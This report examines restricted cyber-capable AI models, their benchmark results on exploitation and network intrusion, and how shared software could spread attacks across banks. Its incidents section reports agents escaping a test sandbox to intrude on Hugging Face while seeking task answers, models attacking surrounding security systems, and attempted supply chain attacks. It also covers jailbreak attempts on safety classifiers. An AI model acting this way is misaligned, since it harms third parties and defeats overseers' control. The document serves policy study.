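# Government access to restricted AI models and the cyber risk to the financial system

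## Restricted models and the authorities that want access to them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build these models and normally sell access to anyone who opens an account. In April 2026, however, Anthropic offered a model called Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations it had approved. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. A restricted model is one offered only to approved organisations, whether the developer chose the restriction or a government ordered it.

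Finance ministries, central banks, and bank and market supervisors (together, "financial authorities") soon wanted access as well. Banks use much the same operating systems, browsers and open-source components as everyone else, and payments and lending tie them to one another. A cyber incident at one firm could therefore disrupt the whole financial system, a danger known as systemic cyber risk. An authority might want access to a restricted model to measure the model's capabilities (evaluation access) or to find and fix flaws in the authority's own systems (defensive access).

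### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. Nearly all programs contain bugs. Most are only a nuisance, but a few let an outsider, for example, read another customer's data or crash a machine remotely. An exploit is the working code or procedure that uses a vulnerability to cause an intrusion or disruption. Developing one takes skill, because a single flaw is often not enough for an attack. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement for the restricted model Mythos Preview, reports that the model chained together several vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core software of most of the world's servers, so that someone with an ordinary user's access could take complete control of the machine.

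The maker of a program repairs a vulnerability by issuing a patch, a correction that every user then has to install. The patch window is the time defenders have to install it before attackers can use the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker does not know about, or that attackers are already using before a fix exists, so there is no patch to install. Mythos Preview found a zero-day in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for tight security. The flaw was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. The maintainers have since patched it.

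Defenders and attackers use the same skill. To fix a flaw, a defender must first find it by reading the code as an attacker would. A large organisation has more candidate flaws than it can fix at once, so the defender must also work out whether the flaw matters, and the surest way is to write an exploit and see if it works. After patching the flaw, the defender runs the exploit again to check that it fails. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write the exploit, then uses the exploit on somebody else's machine. The code can be identical in both cases. The difference is who owns the machine and whether the owner agreed, and usually the only evidence available to a model is what the user says.

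### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations the Mythos models for defensive security work. Anthropic expected other developers to build equally capable models before long, perhaps without adequate safeguards, and it wanted the people who maintain important software to search that software for flaws first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published in June, estimated that other developers would catch up in 6 to 12 months.

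Anthropic listed itself as one of the twelve launch partners. Of the other eleven, Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services make operating systems, browsers or cloud services. NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco make chips or network equipment, and Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike sell security products. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, also joined. JPMorganChase was the only bank, and the list included no public authorities. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software infrastructure also received access, but Anthropic did not name them in the announcement.

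Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits so that partners could initially run the model at scale for free, and gave another $4 million to open-source security organisations. After the credits, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million tokens of output. Partners were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source code. This work is defensive in purpose but can involve attack techniques, since it includes penetration testing, a simulated attack authorised by the system's owner.

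Anthropic also expected partners to share what they learned, to the extent they could. Lawmakers and other critics objected that limits on sharing the findings put smaller organisations at a disadvantage, and in May Anthropic changed its rules, as Quartz (2026) reported. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, had argued in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks. This matters to bank supervisors because a bank in the programme that finds a flaw in widely shared software can warn other banks only if it is allowed to disclose what it found.

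On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 partners, in over 15 countries, to the roughly 50 already in the programme. The new partners worked in fields including power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and each had to meet security requirements before it gained access. Many were vendors whose code other organisations, including governments, depend on. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A payment system or a very large bank would easily reach that scale, but a supervisor might not, since few outsiders run its code. However, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that two public bodies, NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency ENISA, had received access.

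### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. It put Claude Fable 5 on general sale with safeguards. It gave the Glasswing partners access to Claude Mythos 5, which has some of those safeguards lifted, as an upgrade to Mythos Preview at less than half that model's price.

The safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that check for signs of misuse. A classifier can flag a request to Fable 5 as involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival model. When it does, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user receives a notice. Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious, so they sometimes flagged harmless requests, but on average they flagged requests in fewer than 5% of sessions.

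In April Anthropic kept the capability from the public by withholding the whole model. From 9 June anyone could use the model, and Anthropic withheld only unfiltered use, so the restriction depends heavily on the filter. In over 1,000 hours of testing, outside researchers working for a bounty found no universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards in all cases. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

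As a second condition of the release, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days to detect misuse. It would therefore hold information about the weaknesses of any bank or central bank that queried the models about its own code. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data and to log every time its staff viewed it.

The US government suspended all access to both models that summer under an export-control directive. Anthropic later restored Fable 5, and it restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations once the government approved, according to the announcements collected in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

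In August Anthropic added an indirect route to Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk arises when a user can prompt a model directly and try to steer it towards harm. The company therefore put Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, without letting the customer prompt the model. This may well be enough for a bank that only wants its own code checked, but an authority would learn very little from it about what the model could do in an attacker's hands.

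### OpenAI's identity checks

OpenAI took a different approach, at least at first. In February 2026 it had introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that relaxes a model's safeguards for users who verify their identity. On 14 April, a week after the Glasswing launch, it announced an expansion to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Parts of OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) read like a reply to Anthropic. The company did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and preferred objective criteria such as identity verification and "know your customer" checks, which banks use to establish who their clients are. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the change as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

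In May OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compared the levels of access using a published vulnerability in React, a common toolkit for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a working exploit and offered safer help, such as a tool to check which versions were affected. The same model wrote the exploit for a verified defender, along with a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant for a smaller group under stronger verification, built that attack too and demonstrated it on a test server.

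OpenAI's approach does differ from Anthropic's, but the difference is easy to overstate. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, and it said that the first GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5, not significantly more capable. Widening access carries less risk when the model is little stronger than the one already on sale. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced the release of the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 22 June. OpenAI now supplies its cyber models to defenders through the Daybreak programme, and its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers on 10 August. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), Daybreak Blue gave approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's general model at the time, without its system-level cyber guardrails,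 and Daybreak Red gave them the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber. The Next Web reported that members accept monitoring and limits on use and sign legal attestations, and that those with individual accounts have had to use a hardware security key since 1 September.

### The public bodies

Five public bodies recur in the dispute over access, besides the central banks and finance ministries themselves.

- The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together finance ministries, central banks and supervisors, mostly from the G20 economies, to look for weaknesses in the global financial system and recommend remedies.
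- The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) watches for risks to the EU's financial system as a whole and issues warnings and recommendations.
- ENISA advises EU institutions and member states on cybersecurity and helps them cooperate when incidents occur.
- The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and probes their safeguards.
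- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's counterpart in the US Department of Commerce, evaluates models and works with their developers on testing and standards.

None of the five supervises individual banks. That job belongs to central banks and other supervisors.

### Which models are restricted now, and who may use them

As of early December 2026, Anthropic's restricted model is Claude Mythos 5.2. It has the same underlying model as the public Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026). The filter works much as it did in June. Most Fable applications still pass flagged cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

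Security teams now get access to Mythos by applying for it. Anthropic rewrote the rules of its *Cyber Verification Program* on 6 October. The rules set out three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.2.

Defense Access covers work such as responding to incidents, analysing malware and confirming vulnerabilities. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. Individuals can also apply for this tier with a government-issued identity document, although Anthropic elsewhere describes Mythos 5.2 as available to vetted organisations.

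Red Team Access lets users write exploits and carry out authorised penetration testing. Only organisations can apply, including government testing teams, and each can have at most 75 approved users. Applicants must show evidence such as a security certification, along with background checks on staff.

Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on the most critical systems, and Anthropic's examples include interbank transfer infrastructure. Each organisation may have up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government and sets no deadline for the review. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier.

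A central bank could apply to test the payment system it runs, but the US government would take part in the review for the most dangerous kinds of testing. The published rules have no category that plainly fits a supervisor testing the banks it oversees. Ordinary approval covers work on an organisation's own code and infrastructure, and a separate approval covers services to customers, but those banks are neither the supervisor's infrastructure nor its customers.

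OpenAI's nearest equivalent is GPT-6 Cyber, which it announced on 5 November in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI says the model outperforms its general-purpose GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks, and that the company first supplied it to a small group of approved Daybreak Red customers, with all Red customers to follow over the coming weeks. In Shao's account, Google has no separate restricted model of this kind, but offers vetted defenders its frontier model Gemini 4 Argon without cyber guardrails through its Fairwind Program.

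The table lists the main events in order, including the September release of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Axios covered in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic launches Project Glasswing with Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
| 14 April | OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber and introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber | OpenAI |
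| 7 May | OpenAI previews GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure | OpenAI |
| 2 June | Glasswing grows by about 150 organisations | Anthropic |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to approved partners | Anthropic |
| Between 9 June and 21 August | A US export-control directive halts access to both models; access later returns | Anthropic |
| 22 June | OpenAI releases the full GPT-5.5-Cyber | OpenAI |
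| 10 August | OpenAI divides Daybreak into Blue and Red tiers and adds GPT-5.6-Cyber | OpenAI |
| 21 August | Anthropic puts Mythos 5 inside Claude Security | Anthropic |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 and the restricted Mythos 5.1 | Axios |
| 6 October | Anthropic opens three tiers of access to Mythos by application | Anthropic |
| 5 November | OpenAI introduces GPT-6 Cyber for selected customers | OpenAI |
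| 9 November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and the restricted Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic |
| 15 December (scheduled) | Stricter login rules take effect for Defense Access | Anthropic |

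## How well the models attack computer networks

Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their models based on tests by their own staff, and both companies profit when people think a new product is powerful. Outsiders with varying independence have since checked many of the companies' claims. AISI and CAISI run their own tests, though they usually need a developer's consent to test an unreleased model. University researchers designed the main public benchmarks, in one case with developers' staff as co-authors. Security firms have tested models by arrangement with the developers.

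### AISI's tests in spring 2026

AISI's simpler test is the capture-the-flag task, in which a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". The hardest of its four levels, "expert", is meant for people with ten or more years of experience. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

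These tasks measure separate skills, while a real intrusion takes dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must steal passwords, move from machine to machine and extract data from a protected database. AISI estimates that its 32 steps would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps fall into nine milestones, and the model works with Kali Linux, a standard collection of hacking tools, and may use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

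AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, simulates a power plant. The model must cross from ordinary office systems into the industrial controls and disrupt the cooling. The range has only seven steps, but each involves much more work, according to *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks.

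Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the office systems, so the result is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

Several different figures for Mythos Preview are in circulation. They come from three AISI reports.

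| AISI report (2026) | Model | Expert tasks | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 April | Mythos Preview, early version | 73% | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| 30 April | Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 3 of 10 | – |
| 30 April | GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10 | – |
| By early June | Mythos Preview, newer version | – | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| By early June | GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 | Not completed |

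AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the range results improved because AISI received a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. Glasswing partners had been using this stronger version since 7 April, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. AISI's first results therefore understated the capabilities the partners already had.

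The two expert-task figures probably come from the same version of the model. The 68.6% is from AISI's report on GPT-5.5, as cited in *A Mythos moment?*, another BIS paper (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026). The result on The Last Ones was the same in both April reports, which suggests that AISI was still using the early version. The token limit was also the same. Repeat runs or small changes to the task set could easily move the average by four points, because there are few expert tasks, with only eight in the 70-task subset that AISI uses for historical comparisons. GPT-5.5's lead of under three points means little for the same reason.

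Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded in early May that defenders were losing their promised head start faster than expected. That was a fair reading of the published scores, but the comparison used the weaker Mythos Preview.

### Turning known flaws into exploits

Two university benchmarks test one stage of an attack in more detail, writing an exploit for a known flaw. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 real flaws from ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8, the component of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. The model receives the vulnerable software and an input that triggers the flaw, and has two hours to write an exploit that runs forbidden commands and reads a secret. An AI judge checks that the exploit used the intended flaw and not an easier one nearby.

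Mythos Preview exploited the flaw in 157 cases, GPT-5.5 in 120, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, in 15. Mythos Preview therefore succeeded in 17% of all cases, but some of the flaws cannot be exploited. The benchmark's developers told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% can be, which would raise the model's success rate to 25–29% of the exploitable cases.

The researchers had switched off standard defences, such as loading programs at unpredictable places in memory. When they repeated the successful cases with these defences on, most of the exploits failed, but Mythos Preview still succeeded in 45 cases and GPT-5.5 in 21. The researchers had also switched off the models' safeguards. With OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit in any of the cases. The headline scores therefore describe what the models could do for approved users or people who had defeated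 the filters, not for ordinary customers.

The benchmark's authors include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview experiments. But the academic authors designed the benchmark and its methods, and a second study supports the same conclusion.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models on 41 flaws in V8 with every defence on. It scored progress on a scale of 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty line of code to running any command the attacker chooses. The models also saw the patch for each flaw, like an attacker who studies a published fix to target users who have not yet installed it, so the results bear directly on the patch window. Mythos Preview reached the highest level on 18 of the 41 flaws. Of the eight publicly sold models, only GPT-5.5 reached it, on one flaw and only when run inside OpenAI's own coding tool.

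By July this was no longer exceptional. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the most capable models reached the top on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* puts the leading American models' average score at 76.2%. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, scored 32% and never reached the top.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Mythos 5 models

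Newer models have surpassed the spring scores. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI was wary of this result because the model might have seen the flaws in its training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra scored 39% on that test, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The lower score better indicates how the model handles flaws it has never seen. Even so, Astra found and used two zero-days during the second test.

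Astra is also the first model OpenAI has placed at the "Critical" level of its safety framework. At this level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws and develop exploits for them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In expert-led assessments, Astra took over a computer through a hardened browser when the browser opened a file.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on its evaluation, reports more modest abilities. On a benchmark of real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It found a zero-day in a widely used database system that would let an attacker on the same network run commands on the server. But Astra solved none of the hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.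 OpenAI and Irregular evidently define "hardened" differently. Irregular's own browser exploit, for instance, worked in a set-up without the sandbox that normally confines web content.

Anthropic's newer models have had less outside scrutiny. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks, Mythos 5 scored 36.7% and Mythos Preview scored 29.2%, according to Anthropic figures that Epoch AI collected in June. Astra later scored 59%. AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic reports that the model matches or exceeds Mythos 5 across the company's internal cyber tests.

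### What the tests leave out

AISI's ranges are easier to attack than a bank's network. They have no defenders or defensive software, and a model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. They contain fewer machines, users and files than a real company, and their designers made sure a route to the target exists. The model also starts inside the network, although getting in is a large part of many attacks. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, and said it could not be sure about well-defended ones.

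There is a little evidence on how models deal with defences. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), another set of simulated networks, models altered their attack code to get past protective software on the target machines. In Irregular's tasks on avoiding detection, Astra succeeded 52% of the time, almost exactly as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, although it was far ahead on most of Irregular's other tests. Models may therefore be improving more slowly at hiding than at breaking in, which would help firms that watch their networks closely, but one group of tasks is weak evidence.

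The tests' limits on tokens and time make the models look weaker than they are. AISI found that performance was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview kept producing new exploits in ExploitGym well after the two-hour limit.

### Intrusions into real systems

In July 2026, an AI agent broke out of OpenAI's test environment, reached the internet and ran unauthorised code on the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Crisanto and colleagues. OpenAI was running an internal evaluation based on ExploitGym, using GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model with their safeguards off. Hugging Face reported that the agent had gained limited access to internal data and credentials but had changed nothing public.

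Crisanto and colleagues say the agent was looking for the solutions to its tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated in August and found that about 700 agents had taken part, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. By both accounts, nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face.

The Hugging Face intrusion is the best evidence so far that skills measured in tests carry over to real systems, because Hugging Face is a working technology company whose network nobody designed to be broken into. It is still a single case, and OpenAI supplied a great deal of computing power and removed protections that its customers cannot remove. Unlike AISI's ranges, Hugging Face also had defenders who detected the intrusion, with the help of AI that analysed more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days.

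Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic also disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, after a configuration error had connected the tests to the internet. In its documentation for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cites recent disclosures of this kind as a reason for raising its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models to "low" from "very low".

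Later models may be better behaved, but the evidence is mixed. OpenAI built a test in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. However, Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in an AISI simulation, Astra attempted supply chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install.

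Before Mythos, criminals were already using much weaker models to break into poorly maintained networks. Between December 2025 and February 2026, one person broke into nine Mexican government agencies and took data on up to 195 million people. According to Crisanto and colleagues, the attacker relied on two commercial products, Claude Code and GPT-4.1, for much of the technical work. Standard precautions such as installing patches and changing passwords could have closed many of the security holes.

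### Growth, open-weight models and cost

AISI tracks progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take human experts. It times the experts or estimates their times, then finds the longest tasks the model can complete with an 80% success rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year.

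Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend. AISI could not measure by how much, because both models solved nearly all of its longest tasks, and only six of those take an expert eight hours or more. Other groups get similar results. METR's software engineering data imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, and Lyptus Research, which tested models against ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

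Restricting a model helps only until an unrestricted one catches up. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot monitor its use or withdraw it. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The new estimate is based mainly on GLM-5.2, released in June, which matched closed models from February on short tasks and one from November 2025 on the ranges. AISI trusts the range comparison less because it has only a few ranges. It also warned that open-weight models might not repeat the jump Mythos Preview made.

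UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, before its developer, Moonshot AI, released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, slightly further than Opus 4.6 and well short of Mythos Preview. Based on this early result, a gap of around five months still looks about right on this test. The leading American models were averaging 28.5 steps by July. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

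Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that such an attack would cost $5,000–$10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth as much with other leading models, and $50–$100 with cheap ones such as DeepSeek. They assumed that the attack uses about 100 million tokens.

These figures may be too high. At Mythos Preview's prices, they imply that between a quarter and three quarters of the tokens are expensive output tokens. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run on its ranges at about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The most likely reason is that an agent spends most of its tokens rereading its own earlier work, which developers bill at a discount.

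A successful attack costs more than a single run because runs often fail. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a $1.19 run with it would usually fail. Kimi K3 would need ten runs on average for one success. Whichever estimate is right, an organised criminal group could easily afford the attack, so banks cannot rely on the expense to deter attackers.

### Did Anthropic exaggerate?

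The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that some critics dismissed the restrictions on Mythos Preview as a publicity move. Crisanto and colleagues record the accusation that Anthropic was amplifying fear to draw attention to its products. They also cite a word count for 2026, in which Anthropic reportedly used "risk" 336 times and "vulnerability" 128 times, compared with 30 and 10 for OpenAI. The count shows a difference in tone, but Anthropic's warnings may still be correct.

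Independent results support Anthropic's claims about exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend (with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of it.

The case is weaker for finding flaws in the first place. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The start-up AISLE showed that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview. This is weaker evidence against Mythos Preview than it sounds, because recognising a flaw that somebody else has located is easier than finding it in a large body of code. The security firm XBOW called Mythos Preview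 "a major advance", but found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money.

Anthropic was right that the model was dangerous, so the charge that it invented the danger is weak. Critics have a stronger case that the model was not so special. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale on 23 April, 16 days after the Glasswing launch, and no cyber catastrophe followed, though OpenAI's filters may be part of the reason.

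## How a software flaw could threaten the whole financial system

A model that can break into one company's network is a danger to that company. Several more things have to go wrong before it endangers the financial system. The argument that they could has five premises:

1. AI models make software flaws cheaper to find and exploit.
2. Banks and payment systems share software, cloud services and suppliers, so a single flaw can expose many of them.
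3. Attackers can use a flaw before firms install the fix.
4. An outage at several firms blocks payments and leaves other firms short of cash.
5. People then lose confidence in sound firms as well, and pull their money out.

Five official analyses published between June and August 2026 make versions of this argument. Much of the hard evidence comes from older research on payment systems and suppliers.

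### Cheaper attacks and old weaknesses

AI models are unusually well suited to hacking, as Aldasoro and colleagues explain in their BIS paper. An attack follows a fairly standard series of steps, and the target computer responds to each one with an error message, a log entry or a new level of access. This feedback shows immediately whether a step worked, so the model can adjust the next one. Defenders can use the same feedback, but they have to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. AI could therefore help attackers more even if both sides adopt it at the same pace.

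The paper also counts critical flaws in the US National Vulnerability Database, those scoring at least 9 out of 10 for severity. Researchers and companies reported about seven a day in 2018–21, ten a day in 2022–25 and almost 20 a day between 1 April and 18 May 2026. The timing fits the arrival of Mythos Preview, but seven weeks is a short period, and the count also grows with the amount of software and the number of people searching it. At most, the increase suggests that flaws have become easier to find, and it doesn't measure how many of them criminals use.

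*Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a staff note from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), cites figures closer to real attacks. According to CrowdStrike, activity by attackers using AI rose 89% between 2024 and 2025, and intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first machine they entered, 65% less than a year earlier. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and attackers do not report which tools they use, so the first figure in particular is uncertain.

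Most intruders do not need a new flaw. Adrian and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the vast majority of detected attacks involved no malicious software, because the intruders moved through authorised routes and trusted systems. The break-ins at Mexican government agencies also exploited basic weaknesses. Banks therefore have good reason to fix such weaknesses before worrying about Mythos.

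A flaw in a widely used software product poses a greater risk to the financial system than a stolen password, which usually gives attackers access to only one firm, because the flaw exposes every firm that uses the product. In 2023 attackers exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, and stole data from more than two thousand organisations, including many financial institutions. *Cyber Vulnerabilities at Large US Financial Institutions and Their Third-Party Service Providers* (Chang, Dice and colleagues, 2025) puts the estimated cost at over $10 billion. The attack did not stop payments, however.

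### Twenty banks and one component

A hypothetical example shows why shared software matters. Suppose each of twenty banks has a 2% chance per year that an attacker finds a flaw that disables it. On average, attackers disable 0.4 banks per year (20 × 0.02).

If every bank has its own software, the flaws are independent. The chance that exactly *k* banks go down in a year is then

C(20, *k*) × 0.02^*k* × 0.98^(20 − *k*),

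where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* banks out of twenty. Adding this up for every *k* from 5 to 20 gives about 0.004%, or once in roughly 26,000 years.

Now suppose all twenty banks use the same component, and any flaw would be in that component. Each bank still has a 2% chance of going down, but if one goes down, they all do.

| | Separate flaws | One shared component |
|---|---|---|
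| Average number of banks down per year | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance that at least one bank goes down | 33% | 2% |
| Chance that five or more go down | 0.004% | 2% |
| Chance that all twenty go down | Practically zero | 2% |

A supervisor who looked only at individual banks would see no difference between separate flaws and a shared one. The shared component would even look safer in most years, because at least one bank goes down about every three years with separate flaws but only once in fifty years with the shared one.

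The shared case is an exaggeration, because real banks run different versions of a program, configure them differently, and depend on some components much more than others. But even if only a tenth of each bank's risk comes from the common component, the chance of losing five or more banks is about 0.2%, roughly 50 times the figure for separate flaws.

The example leaves out a benefit of sharing, which is that a large supplier can spend far more on security than a small bank can. Suppose that moving to the shared supplier cuts each bank's risk from 2% to 0.5%. The move is sensible for each bank, but it raises the chance that five or more go down together from 0.004% to 0.5%, a roughly 130-fold increase.

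If AI models make hacking easier and raise the original 2% risk to 4%, the chance of losing five or more banks rises to about 0.1% with separate flaws and to 4% with a shared component.

### How much banks share

Adrian and colleagues base their case on this kind of correlation. They argue that AI models endanger the financial system much more because of their scale than because they might invent new types of attack. A model can find a weakness in a widely used operating system or cloud service and help an attacker quickly exploit it against many institutions.

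Chang and colleagues used data from CyberCube, which analyses cyber risk for insurers, to measure how many suppliers large US financial firms have in common. The data covered the 100 largest US banks and the 100 largest other financial firms, such as asset managers. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Microsoft Exchange Online, Cloudflare and DigiCert each had links to at least 95 firms in each group. CyberCube rated about 55% of some 200 widely shared suppliers as high-risk, compared with 27% of the banks. The data show that banks use the same suppliers but not how much they depend on them, since a bank may use a company's servers to run its payments or only to host its careers page.

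The researchers also simulated attacks on the suppliers. In one scenario, destructive malware hit a cloud provider and affected between one and 90 large banks. The median loss for all the banks together was $0.2 billion, but one simulation in a thousand produced a loss above $43.5 billion. Mostly small losses with a few very large ones are to be expected when firms share a supplier.

The paper's headline result, that catastrophic losses could be up to about 60 times larger than routine ones, overstates the gap because the researchers added together the extreme losses from six different scenarios. The largest single scenario for banks, a theft of data from an e-commerce platform, would cost $83.9 billion, about 24 times the $3.5 billion they estimated for an extremely bad year of routine incidents. However, the simulations leave out any spread from one financial firm to another.

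Banks do not always know which suppliers are critical. In July 2024, a fault at CrowdStrike crashed computers at banks around the world. Until then, bank risk teams had generally not considered CrowdStrike a critical supplier, according to Risk.net's *CrowdStrike outage spurs rethink on ‘critical’ vendors*. A security chief at a large global bank said banks thought of such firms as utilities and never imagined them going down.

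### The race to install fixes

Banks have traditionally had a fair amount of time to patch software flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, and often gives it up to 90 days to prepare a patch before publishing. Attackers have then usually needed days or weeks to turn the published description into a working exploit. The European Systemic Risk Board's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) argues that these delays are collapsing, and that the newest models can reportedly cut the whole process to less than a day.

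The patch helps the attacker, as it did in the ExploitBench tests. By comparing the program before and after the update, a model can find the lines the maker changed, and therefore where the flaw was. However, a bank's payment system usually sits behind several more layers of defence than the browser component in those tests.

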